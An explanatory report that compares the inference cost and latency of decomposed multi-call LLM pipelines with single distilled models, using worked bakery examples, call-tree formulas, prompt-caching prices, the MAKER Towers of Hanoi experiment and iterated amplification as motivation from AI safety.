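# Inference cost and latency of decomposed reasoning pipelines and of single distilled models

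## The two designs and how their costs are counted

Running a large language model costs money, either for hardware and electricity or for rental fees, and users have to wait while it produces text. Engineers call the running cost the inference cost, to distinguish it from the cost of training, which a developer pays before anyone uses the model. For a hard question, the inference cost depends heavily on how the work is organised. One option is a decomposed pipeline, a program that splits the task into subtasks, gives each to a separate model call and combines the answers. If the calls have roles (planner, critic, judge) and read one another's output, the pipeline is usually called a multi-agent system. The other option is to train one model to do the whole task in a single run. Developers mostly do this by distillation, which means training a model, called the distilled model, on the outputs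 of a more expensive model or pipeline so that it reproduces them at lower cost.

The two designs differ in what an outsider can see. A pipeline passes text from one call to the next, so a person or a checking program can read each step and object to it, though they cannot see what happens inside a call. A distilled model may also write out some working before its answer, but that working need not follow the pipeline's steps. The competitiveness penalty for using the more visible design is the pipeline's cost or latency divided by the single model's at equal quality. The ratios for cost and latency can be quite different.

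### One question through both designs

Suppose a bakery wants to know which of three delivery contracts would be cheapest next year, and supplies its order figures and the terms of each contract. In the pipeline, one call splits the question into three subquestions, one per contract. Three solver calls then each work out the yearly cost under one contract. They can run at the same time, since none depends on another's result. A last call merges the three results into a recommendation. If the recommendation looks odd, the bakery can open the three results and find, say, that one solver left out the fuel surcharge. The distilled model receives the same question, writes brief working and names a contract.

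Models read and write text in tokens, fragments that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. In this example, each of the five calls reads 1,200 tokens and writes 300, while the distilled model reads 500 and writes 400. These figures are invented for easy arithmetic, but a pipeline call does read more than the bare question, because its prompt also holds instructions for its role and any text it needs from earlier calls. The merging call's prompt, for instance, includes 900 tokens of solvers' answers in addition to its instructions.

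### Why written tokens cost more

Reading a prompt and writing an answer put different loads on the hardware. In the reading phase, called prefill, the chip processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and builds a key-value cache, a store of intermediate results reused for later tokens, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains. The chip's arithmetic units are fully busy, so prefill is compute-bound. The writing phase, called decoding, produces one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to load the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the cache from memory. This loading takes most of the time, so decoding is memory-bound. Decoding draws less power than prefill at any moment but runs for many more steps.

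Servers reduce the waste by decoding many sequences in a batch. One fetch of the weights then serves every sequence in the batch, so the fetching time per sequence falls as the batch grows, until arithmetic becomes the limit. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) points out that each sequence still has to reread its own key-value cache, whatever the batch size, and that this takes longer as the context grows.

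*Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026) puts these pieces into a formula. For a call that reads *x* tokens and writes *y* tokens, on a server that is decoding *B* sequences at once, the two phases together take

(*ax*² + *bx* + *c*) + *y*(*d* + *eB* + *fBx*)

where *a* to *f* are constants. The first bracket is prefill. Its squared term comes from attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, and whose work grows with the number of pairs. The second bracket is the time per written token: *d* for loading the weights, and the rest for the size of the batch and the length of the context. With the prompt and the load held fixed, then, the wait is a constant start-up plus an amount proportional to the length of the answer.

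Whether prefill or decoding dominates depends on the job. Reasoning workloads, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, run almost entirely in the decoding regime, according to *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026). *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) argues that energy studies have neglected prefill, which matters more as prompts lengthen. In a pipeline of five calls, prefill dominates if each call rereads a hundred-page document, and decoding dominates if each call reasons at length about a short question.

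List prices roughly follow the asymmetry between reading and writing tokens. Anthropic's launch announcement *Claude Sonnet 5* lists prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those rates, the pipeline costs $0.027, with $0.012 for its 6,000 read tokens and $0.015 for its 1,500 written tokens. The distilled model costs $0.005, with $0.001 for reading and $0.004 for writing. If the two answers are equally good, the competitiveness penalty in money is the ratio of these totals, 5.4.

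That figure assumes that both designs run at the same price per token. Developers often distil into a smaller model, and if its tokens cost half as much, the penalty doubles to 10.8. List prices are also an imperfect guide to hardware costs. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a documentation page, lists written tokens at exactly five times the price of read ones for both Claude Haiku 3, at $0.25 per million read, and Claude Opus 3, at $15. Because the ratio is the same despite a sixtyfold difference in price, it looks more like a commercial convention than a measurement. Costs would also differ for someone running a model on their own half-idle machine, where the three solvers could share each fetch of the weights and so cost little more than one.

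The cost comparison also depends on which tokens are counted. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines the cost of a multi-agent workflow as the total length of the messages that its calls write, which excludes the prompts they reread. By that measure, the bakery's pipeline uses 3.75 times as many tokens as the distilled model (1,500 against 400). If read tokens are counted too, the ratio is 8.3 (7,500 against 900). The ratio in money lies between the two. A reported "token cost" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which tokens it includes.

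### Prompt caching

Much of a pipeline's input is repeated, since several calls may begin with the same instructions and question. Prompt caching lets a provider store the key-value cache for a repeated passage and reuse it instead of running the prefill again. Under its 2025 terms, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store a passage for five minutes, 2 times to store it for an hour, and 0.1 times for each later read. If two calls use a passage within five minutes, it costs 1.35 times the normal price of one read, compared with 2 times without caching. With one-hour storage, two calls cost 2.1 times that price, so caching saves money only if at least three calls use the passage.

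Repeated reading has since become cheaper on some models. According to Anthropic, the rate is 0.05 times the input price on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 times on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Caching works only on identical text. Google Cloud's *Prompt caching*, which covers the Claude models that Google resells, states this condition and says that cached text lasts five minutes, a period that restarts with each use. A pipeline's fixed instructions meet the condition, but the text its calls have just written does not, such as the 900 tokens of solvers' answers that the merging call reads. Caching also doesn't reduce the cost of output tokens. Even if the pipeline's input were free, its output would still cost $0.015, three times the distilled model's total cost.

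Caching also shortens the wait, mainly for long prompts. Around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported that caching cut the delay before the first output token from 11.5 seconds to 2.4 seconds on a 100,000-token prompt, but only from 1.6 seconds to 1.1 seconds on a 10,000-token prompt.

### Waiting time and the critical path

The cost of a pipeline is the sum over all its calls, but the waiting time depends only on the critical path, the longest chain of calls that must run one after another. In the bakery's pipeline, that chain is the split, one solver and the merge. The other two solvers run in parallel with the first and add no waiting time as long as they finish no later. Each of the three calls on the critical path writes 300 tokens, so at 100 tokens a second the bakery waits 9 seconds. The distilled model writes its 400 tokens in 4 seconds. The pipeline therefore takes 2.25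 times as long as the distilled model, which is less than half the ratio of their costs.

This calculation leaves out the start-up time of each call. In Anthropic's figures, 1.1 seconds remained after caching, so a call then probably had a fixed delay of about a second, most of it unrelated to reading. Adding one second per call makes the waits 12 and 5 seconds, a ratio of 2.4. The change is small here, but it would be larger for a pipeline with many short steps in a row.

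How a pipeline arranges its calls can affect latency more than how many calls it makes. One workflow that Li and colleagues formalise is an adversarial debate, in which one call argues for an answer, another argues against it, each replies to the other's latest message, and a judge reads the transcript. With a single round of rebuttal this also takes five calls, but each must wait for the previous one to finish. At the same token counts the debate would cost the same $0.027 and take 15 seconds, a time penalty of 3.75. In their interactive debate, the debaters write in parallel within each round, so an extra debater raises the cost but hardly affects latency. Adding levels to the decomposition raises both cost and latency.

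### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims that pipelines are "ten times more expensive" or "no better than a single model" often use different baselines. The table extends the example to the baselines researchers commonly choose, with the same prices and writing speed. The quick call's length of 50 tokens is also invented.

| Design | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
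| Five-call pipeline | 6,000 | 1,500 | $0.027 | 9 s |
| Same model, one quick call | 500 | 50 | $0.0015 | 0.5 s |
| Same model, one long call for equal money | 500 | 2,600 | $0.027 | 26 s |
| Same model, one long call for equal time | 500 | 900 | $0.010 | 9 s |
| Model trained on the pipeline's outputs | 500 | 400 | $0.005 | 4 s |

The pipeline costs 18 times as much as a quick call and takes 18 times as long. This ratio reflects the added expense and delay of longer reasoning. A single model that wrote out long working would also cost many times more than one that answered at once, so the ratio is no reason to prefer hidden steps to visible ones. It is useful for deciding whether a question deserves extra effort at all.

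An equal-budget comparison gives the same untrained model, in one run, the budget that the pipeline uses across five calls, and measures the difference in quality. This is the right test of whether splitting a task is a good use of tokens, but it has to specify whether the budget is money or time. For the pipeline's $0.027, the single model can write 2,600 tokens, which takes 26 seconds. In the pipeline's 9 seconds, it can write only 900 tokens, for $0.010. A pipeline that does worse than the single model at equal cost might still be better for a user who cannot wait 26 seconds.

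The comparison with a model trained on the pipeline's outputs tests whether the external steps can be dropped after they have been used for training. This comparison is the one relevant to whether cheap distillation makes external reasoning uneconomic. It also needs the most care. The penalty of 5.4 holds only if the distilled model answers users' actual questions as well as the pipeline does. The table omits the cost of producing the training data and training the model, which the savings cover only after enough queries.

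### Why AI safety researchers ask

AI safety researchers' interest in this ratio goes back largely to Paul Christiano. In 2016 he described a thought experiment in which a person, Hugh, has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgement. Nobody could run HCH, because its call tree, a diagram of who asks whom for help, branches forever.

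Iterated amplification is a training method built on amplification, which means getting better answers from a model by letting it consult many copies of itself on subquestions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested a version in which an expert H receives a question and poses a series of subquestions. Copies of a model X answer them, and H composes a final answer from the replies. X then learns to predict that final answer directly. The improved X answers the subquestions in later rounds, so H and the copies keep producing somewhat better answers than X alone, and X keeps learning to match them. Because human time is scarce, a second model learns to imitate H's choices and generates most of the training data.

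The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a 64-point network, and used a hand-written program in place of H. X learned to solve them almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. This shows that the training loop can work when someone already knows a good decomposition. As the paper acknowledges, the results are no evidence that people can decompose messy real questions.

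Christiano and colleagues report that running the decompositions directly, as a recursive program, was not efficient for any of their five tasks. Their finished model discards the hierarchy. It approximates the answers of an exponentially large team, but the procedure it has learned will generally not mirror the team's. The slow decomposition is used only in training, and users receive only the fast model, so the steps a person could have inspected are no longer there when a user asks a question.

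A cautious developer could skip the last step and keep using the external tree, but someone would then have to pay for it on every query. In his slides *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) asked that the aligned version of an AI system (one that does what its operators intend) be nearly as efficient as the ordinary version, because otherwise there is an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. He applied this standard to the finished system, not to the tree itself. But a pipeline in daily use is a finished system, so the standard applies to it, and a penalty of 5.4 is far from "nearly as efficient".

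Commercial developers already advertise the saving. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) announced four openly licensed models, which the company says it trained by iterated distillation and amplification. It says it wants the model to internalise the reasoning process instead of searching longer at the time of use. This is the company's account of its own product.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, split competitiveness into training competitiveness, which concerns producing the system, and performance competitiveness, which concerns whether the finished product can fill the uses people have for it. A pipeline of existing models needs little or no new training, but each query costs more and takes longer than with a single distilled model. Distillation moves the expense into training, so the training expense per query is much higher for a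 developer with a few thousand queries than for one with a few billion.

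## How cost and delay grow with the depth of the decomposition

The bakery's pipeline splits its question once. A harder question may need further splits. For example, the solver for one delivery contract could divide its work into fuel, drivers and late fees, and hand each part to another call. The calls then form a call tree with branching factor *b*, the number of parts at each split, and depth *d*, the number of splits between the original question and the smallest parts. The bakery's tree has *b* = 3 and *d* = 1.

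### Counting the calls in a tree

*Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024) describes a general way to analyse such pipelines. One draws the pipeline as a graph whose nodes are either model calls or ordinary programs, works out the cost of each node, and then works out the cost of the whole. For a regular tree the sum is short. The questions that need splitting number 1 at the top, *b* on the next level, then *b*², and so on down to the last split, which adds up to (*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1). Each of them takes two calls, one to split and one to merge. The *b*ᵈ questions at the bottom take one call each, so the total is

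2(*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1) + *b*ᵈ

The critical path is *d* splits, then one answer at the bottom, then *d* merges, or 2*d* + 1 calls. The table applies both formulas to trees with three parts per split, using the bakery's figures for every call (1,200 tokens read, 300 written, 100 tokens a second, $2 and $10 per million tokens).

| Depth | Calls | Calls in sequence | Cost | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
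| 1 | 5 | 3 | $0.027 | 9 s |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | $0.092 | 15 s |
| 3 | 53 | 7 | $0.29 | 21 s |
| 4 | 161 | 9 | $0.87 | 27 s |
| 5 | 485 | 11 | $2.62 | 33 s |
| 6 | 1,457 | 13 | $7.87 | 39 s |

Each extra level slightly more than triples the cost but adds only six seconds of waiting time, so cost grows exponentially with depth while waiting time grows linearly.

The wait grows linearly with depth only if the pipeline can run enough calls in parallel. At depth 4, it has to run 81 calls at once. If the account allows only ten at a time, and the pipeline finishes each level before starting the next, the tree takes 21 rounds of calls (63 seconds) instead of 9. Each merge also has to wait for the slowest of its three parts, so uneven answer lengths add further delay.

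The tree must also be balanced to keep delay low. A pipeline that splits a task into 64 pieces, two parts at a time, makes 190 calls wherever it places the splits. The critical path is 13 calls if it halves the task each time, but 127 if it splits off a single piece each time, so the wait is almost ten times as long for the same cost.

Finally, the formula assumes that no two branches contain the same question. If a question repeats, the program can store the first answer and reuse it. In the extreme case, where all the parts of every split are identical, only 2*d* + 1 different calls remain. For a tree of depth 20 with two parts per split, that is 41 calls instead of 3.1 million.

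Cost grows exponentially with depth, but it stays proportional to the amount of work at the bottom of the tree. A tree with three parts per split makes 2*L* − 1 calls for *L* bottom-level pieces, or about two calls per piece. With ten parts per split, it makes about 1.2 calls per piece. Wide, shallow trees are cheaper and quicker than narrow, deep ones, as long as one call can handle all the parts of a split. A single split into 81 pieces needs only 83 calls, three of them in sequence, but one call has to generate all 81 subquestions and another has to merge 24,300 tokens of answers.

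Depth sharply increases the tree's disadvantage against a single distilled model only if training has shortened what the model has to write for the same question. Otherwise, a deep tree may even be faster. If the distilled model has learned a shortcut and still answers in 400 tokens for $0.005, the depth-4 tree costs 174 times as much and takes almost 7 times as long. If the model's working instead grows with the task, from 400 tokens for three pieces to 10,800 tokens for 81, the model costs $0.109 and takes 108 seconds. The tree then costs 8 times as much but finishes in a quarter of the time.

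### Chains and the price of rereading

Many tasks can't be split into parts that run in parallel, because each step needs the result of the one before. Parallel capacity can't reduce the latency of such a chain, but the designer can still choose how much input each step receives.

In a chain where every call receives 1,000 tokens of fixed instructions plus the whole history, and each step writes 300 tokens, the tenth step reads 3,700 tokens and the hundredth reads 30,700. Over *n* steps, the chain reads 1,000*n* + 150*n*(*n* − 1) tokens, which is quadratic in *n*. If each step instead receives only the instructions and a 200-token note on the current state, it must also write an updated note for the next step. Each step then reads 1,200 tokens and writes 500, however long the chain, so the total is linear in *n*.

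The note makes short contexts more expensive at first, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Without caching, the two designs cost the same at nine steps, and short contexts are cheaper from the tenth. Prompt caching delays this crossover because it shrinks the quadratic term, though it doesn't remove it. Short contexts become cheaper only from the 59th step at Anthropic's 2025 rates for five-minute caching, and from the 114th at the newer cache-read rate of 0.05 times the input price.

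| Design | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call writes all the steps | $0.03 | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Each call rereads the history, no caching | $0.08 | $3.47 | $305 |
| Each call rereads the history, with caching | $0.04 | $0.69 | $34 |
| Short separate contexts, no caching | $0.07 | $0.74 | $7.40 |
| Short separate contexts, with caching | $0.06 | $0.56 | $5.60 |

The top row shows that a single uninterrupted run is the cheapest design at every length, because the provider charges for the prompt and each written token only once. This complicates the usual argument for decomposition, since short contexts save nothing at list prices when a model can write the whole chain in one run. They do save money compared with a loop that resends its history on every call, which is how a model usually works when it has to wait for a search result or a tool's output between steps.

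List prices don't reflect the full cost of a long run, because the hardware spends more time on each token as the context grows. In *Position: Scaling LLM Agents Requires Asymptotic Analysis with LLM Primitives*, Meyerson and Qiu (2025) propose a measure that accounts for context length. They define the cost of one model execution, which produces one token, as the size of the model multiplied by the length of the string it processes. By this measure, a run that writes twice as many tokens costs roughly four times as much, so splitting a long run into short ones saves a great deal. They add that if the true cost rises faster than the length of the string, the differences between designs will generally be larger. However, the measure overstates the cost of long runs, because a key-value cache avoids most of the recomputation it implies. Multiplying by model size does seem right, and it suggests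 a saving that the table omits, since a short, simple step may need only a small model, at a fraction of the price per token.

### Debates, in which calls read one another

The interactive debate described earlier combines both patterns, since the calls within a round run in parallel but the rounds run in sequence. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a formula for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as one debate, so that it can compare debate with simple voting at equal token use.

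Let one independent answer read a prompt of *c* tokens and write ℓ tokens. In a debate of *K* participants over *T* rounds, the *KT* calls each read the prompt and write a message. In every round after the first, each of the *K* participants also reads the *K* − 1 messages that the others wrote in the previous round. Dividing the total by the size of one independent answer gives

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

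where *r* = ℓ/(*c* + ℓ) is the share of written tokens in one independent answer. It lies near 0 for a long document with a short verdict and near 1 for a short question with long reasoning.

For three participants and two rounds, the formula reduces to 6 + 6*r*. With the earlier distilled model's 500 tokens read and 400 written, *r* is 0.44, and the debate uses 7,800 tokens, 8.7 times the 900 used by a single answer. It costs only 7.0 times as much, because the tokens it uses beyond those of six independent answers are all read tokens, which are cheaper. The wait doubles from 4 seconds to 8, since only two calls lie on the critical path. Some studies instead report latency as the summed time of all calls, which *PACE* also allows, and this gives 24 seconds for the same debate.

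Debates quickly become expensive as participants are added, because the rereading term grows with the square of their number. Five participants over three rounds use as many tokens as 15 + 40*r* answers. If everyone rereads all earlier rounds instead of only the last, the total rises to 15 + 75*r* and also grows with the square of the number of rounds.

The formula is accurate only if it correctly describes which calls read which messages. In a debate of that size among copies of a small model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a *k* of 22.4. The calls wrote about 420 tokens each, and an independent answer used 874 in total, which suggests an *r* near 0.5 and a predicted *k* of about 34. Perhaps the participants passed on only part of their messages, or the server's count left out cached prompt tokens, a fault he warns about. Logged tokens are safer to compare than the formula's predictions.

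### MAKER and the case for one step per call

A single long run was the cheapest way to write out a chain, but that is of little use if the answer is wrong. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, a run of 100 steps is free of errors in 37% of attempts, and a run of 1,000 steps in about one attempt in 23,000. Rerunning the 1,000-step task until it produced a correct final answer would cost about $70,000, assuming a correct answer could be recognised. If each step could be checked separately, only the 1% that failed would need rerunning, which would add a few cents to the $5.60 for short contexts.

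*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system built at Cognizant's AI laboratory. MAKER takes this idea to its limit by having each call perform exactly one step, and it replaces the checker with a vote. Each call receives the current state and the general strategy, and returns an action and the resulting state, which becomes part of the next call's prompt. The prompt leaves out the rest of the history, so earlier text cannot interfere with the current step.

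For each step, MAKER keeps sampling answers until one of them has *k* more votes than any other (this *k* is unrelated to the one in the debate formula). Suppose that the right answer has probability *p* and competes with a single wrong one. The right answer then wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

A small lead is enough if the model is usually right. With an error rate of 0.22% per sample and a required lead of *k* = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in 93 million steps, so a task of a million steps has a 99% chance of finishing without an error. With *k* = 2, that chance is below 1%.

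Before counting answers, MAKER also discards any that break the required format or exceed a length limit. Meyerson and colleagues first tried a program that repaired badly formatted answers, but found that these answers tended to contain faulty reasoning too. Errors were also more common in long answers, with a rate of around 0.1% for short answers and around 10% for those longer than about 700 tokens. One very long answer misread which disk lay on top of a peg, then kept repeating itself until it reached the limit.

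Overlong answers were too rare to change the average error rate much. Discarding suspicious answers mattered because wrong answers cluster on the same steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two steps in the whole task. The count was much higher with the lenient program and a generous length limit, and the stricter rules reduced it.

### The expected cost

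Let the task have *s* steps, let each call handle *m* of them, and let *c* be the price of sampling one step once. The expected cost of the whole task is then approximately

*csk* / (*p*ᵐ⁻¹(2*p* − 1))

The factor 2*p* − 1 is the average amount by which each vote increases the right answer's lead. When the model is right only slightly more than half the time, the lead grows slowly and voting becomes expensive. The factor *p*ᵐ⁻¹ appears because a vote over several steps counts only if the whole sequence matches, which is rare for long sequences. If only a share *v* of answers passes the format and length rules, the cost is also divided by *v*.

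When each call handles one step, total cost grows as *s* ln *s*, where *s* is the number of steps. Adding steps increases the number of calls in direct proportion and also raises the vote lead *k* needed for a given chance of overall success, which grows with the logarithm of *s*. At a 0.22% error rate, a task a thousand times longer than MAKER's would need *k* = 4 instead of 3 for a 95% chance of success. The votes for one step can run in parallel, so waiting time grows only in proportion to *s*.

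Meyerson and colleagues stress that cost grows exponentially with *m*, and conclude that tasks should go to the model one step at a time. How strongly the law supports this conclusion depends on the error rate. If the model errs on 10% of steps, putting 10 steps in a call multiplies the cost by 2.6, and putting in 100 multiplies it by more than 30,000. At the 0.22% error rate, with *k* held at 3, 10 steps per call add only 2% to the cost and 100 steps add 24%, but 1,000 steps multiply it by 9 and 10,000 steps multiply it by billions.

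The law also leaves out the instructions repeated in every call, and sharing those among ten steps could easily save more than 2%. But it understates the cost of large calls by assuming that all wrong sequences agree on one rival, as the paper points out, and by keeping *p* constant as the context grows. The law rules out voting on very long runs, but it does not establish that one step per call is cheaper than five.

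### A million moves without an error

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution roughly doubles in length with each added disk, reaching 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks. Reasoning models of early 2025 reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), Cognizant's announcement of MAKER, they failed completely beyond about eight.

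Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each candidate model's error rate on a sample of single moves and used the cost law to project the cost of a 95% chance of success at October 2025 prices. The projection was possible because the error rates stayed stable as the number of disks rose.

| Model | Price per million written tokens | Error rate per move | Lead needed (*k*) | Projected cost |
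|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | $0.20 | 3.6% | 6 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | $1.60 | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | $4.40 | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | $0.40 | 35.7% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $5.00 | 18.4% | 12 | $71,200 |

Price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a pipeline, as the table shows. gpt-4.1-nano costs a quarter as much per written token as gpt-4.1-mini, but it needs about 100 votes per move instead of 3 and ends up 12 times as expensive. o3-mini, a reasoning model, has the lowest error rate of the five, but not by enough to reduce the number of votes needed, so its higher price brings no benefit. The team passed over gpt-oss-20B, the cheapest model, only because its hosting service was less reliable.

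The team ran the puzzle on gpt-4.1-mini with *k* = 3 and a limit of 750 output tokens per answer. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Voting settled most moves in the first three rounds, and the number still undecided fell exponentially after that. One move needed 18 rounds, and the team could not identify why.

The $3,500 is a projected cost. Three votes per move come to about 3.2 million calls, which generate an average of 538 tokens each, or about 1.7 billion in total. Generating these tokens costs about $2,700, and reading the prompts accounts for the rest. Every step of the reasoning is open to inspection, but there is too much text to inspect it all without a program.

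Delay is a bigger problem than cost. At 100 tokens a second, a million moves in strict sequence would take about 65 days, even if all the votes for each move ran in parallel. For this puzzle, a program can calculate every correct position in advance, so a test can sample many moves at once, as the team did when it measured the error rates. That would not be possible in a real task whose intermediate results are unknown.

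### Two objections to the Hanoi run

A beginning programmer can write a few lines of code that list all the puzzle's moves in seconds. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and reply that they wanted a task of adjustable length to test whether model calls can stay reliable. That is a fair answer about reliability, since the voting scheme doesn't rely on the puzzle having a short program.

The MAKER run is still poor evidence about cost. The paper claims a "multi-agent advantage", meaning a solution out of reach of any single-agent system, but its experiments excluded models with access to tools. A single call that reads 500 tokens and writes a 300-token program to solve the puzzle costs $0.004 at the prices used earlier, so MAKER costs close to a million times as much. The program is short because the puzzle repeats the same subproblems: moving 20 disks means moving 19, then the largest one,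 then the same 19 again. MAKER pays for every repetition. Its cost law is more relevant to long tasks whose steps each need a judgement about language, because no short program can do them. Error rates are harder to measure in those tasks because the individual steps have no answer key.

People also supplied the decomposition. Every prompt contained the complete strategy: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk clockwise, and otherwise it should make the only legal move that does not involve that disk. Cognizant writes that MAKER "focuses on flawless execution of a known plan." The team supplied the plan to separate following a plan from finding one. It reports that models asked to solve the puzzle without help most often suggest the same strategy, so a model could probably have supplied the plan in this case. Meyerson and Qiu allow the same shortcut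 in the analysis of algorithms generally and call it "oracle decomposition". The analyst assumes that a good way to split the problem is available, works out the benefit, and looks for a practical method afterwards.

The assumption removes what may be the most expensive part of a real pipeline, which is finding the steps. The cost law has no term for this, whereas the call tree has a split call at every internal node, and a bad split can ruin everything beneath it. Voting helps with splits only if the model proposes a good one more often than any particular bad one. If the right answer has a 40% chance against a single rival with 60%, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23% of the time and requiring a ten-vote lead selects it 2% of the time, so paying for more votes makes the result worse. A few steps like this are enough to make a million-step task fail.

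Meyerson and colleagues began to address this problem with a version of MAKER that generates its own decompositions. One set of model calls proposes ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and another set votes on the proposals. The system repeats this on each part, then merges the results, again by vote. With gpt-4.1-mini and a fixed depth of 5, accuracy rose with the number of votes, reaching 100% on products of two five-digit numbers and 95% on products of two six-digit numbers.

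A full tree of depth 5 with two parts per split has 94 calls, according to the call-tree formula. This scheme replaces each call with 2*k* − 1 proposals and at least *k* votes, so even with *k* = 3 one multiplication could take between 750 and 940 calls.

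## What training can remove from the cost, and what it cannot

In the bakery example, the distilled model costs $0.022 less than the pipeline. Half of that saving comes from reading 5,500 fewer tokens and half from writing 1,100 fewer. Some of those tokens were overhead, but the pipeline used others for work that the distilled model now has to do in some other way.

Most of the pipeline's overhead is input tokens, because every call needs its own instructions and context. A single model that did all the work in one call would process the question only once, which would save most of these tokens even without training on contracts. Prompt caching already gives the pipeline part of this benefit.

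A pipeline that votes generates several answers for each one it keeps, and one that searches generates branches it abandons. A model trained only on the winning answers can write one answer directly, which removes at least two-thirds of the output tokens if the pipeline used three votes per step. However, the votes were there to catch errors. To match MAKER's reliability without them, a single model could make only about one wrong move in 93 million, whereas gpt-4.1-mini made about one in 450.

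Distilling into a smaller model lowers the price of every token, but a pipeline can get some of the same saving by running its easy steps on small models.

The last saving comes from skipping steps whose results the model has learned. After thousands of similar comparisons, a model may recognise which contract is cheapest at a given order volume without adding up a year of deliveries. This saving matters most on deep tasks, where, as the depth-4 tree showed, whether external reasoning stays practical depends largely on how many steps a model can learn to skip.

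### Buying cheaper answers with more training

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much extra training compute it takes to reduce inference compute, and the reverse. The table converts their figures from powers of ten. Each row compares two ways of reaching the same performance.

| Technique | Training compute | Compute per answer |
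|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | 16 times more | 5 times less |
| Prune (delete unimportant weights and retrain) | 5 times more | 10 times less |
| Search ahead in the board game Hex | 10 times less | 40 times more |
| Sample many programs, when checking is expensive | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Sample many programs, when checking is cheap | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |

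The last three rows, read in reverse, show how much training can reduce the need for search. When answers are hard to check, ten times the training compute cuts the compute per answer about 28-fold. The million-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in it.

For tasks that divide into easier subtasks, researchers expected that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer would reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. They relied on judgement because they found too little data on decomposition to fit a curve. Their estimates also cover only models up to GPT-4, before developers routinely trained models to write long reasoning, so they are mainly of historical interest.

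### A fixed amount of sequential work per token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Most of the work within a layer happens in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A model with 80 layers therefore runs 80 stages in sequence to produce each token, whether the question is easy or hard. If a problem needs a thousand steps that each depend on the last, the model has to generate intermediate results as tokens and use them as input, use a method with fewer steps, or guess.

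Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines a TC⁰ circuit family as one circuit for each input size, with bounded depth and a width that can grow polynomially with the input. Such a family can closely approximate any fixed-depth transformer that answers without written reasoning. Deciding whether a route connects two points on a map is probably beyond TC⁰, so these transformers probably can't do it for maps of every size. This conclusion relies on a standard but unproven assumption of complexity theory.

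Written reasoning, or chain of thought, removes this barrier. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the usual proofs have the transformer imitate a simple computer, with the written tokens recording the computer's state and memory after each step. How much power this adds depends on the length of the chain:

- If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little, according to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023). *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that such a model remains within TC⁰.
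- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) reports this result, and also that *T* written steps are enough to simulate any Boolean circuit with *T* gates.
- If it grows polynomially, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, a result that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits to Merrill and Sabharwal.

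The content of the written tokens matters as well as their number. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if filler replaces the chain, accuracy falls to the maximum a transformer can reach without a chain, which is chance for the most sequential tasks. The paper also tested small transformers on group word problems, which ask for the combined effect of a long series of operations, such as reshufflings of the same few cards. With a chain, the models were always right at every input length, but accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

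These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't establish how many of the bakery model's 400 written tokens are necessary, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that few lower bounds on the length of a chain are known. Some of a model's working could well be padding that training can remove without loss.

Two experiments from 2021, cited in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), show the same bottleneck in models of practical size. In one, the accuracy of a model with 6 billion weights on school mathematics problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2% when researchers trained it to answer without intermediate steps. In the other, the success rate of Codex, an early programming model, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. Newer models can presumably do more in one pass, but the theory suggests that this raises the limit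 without removing it.

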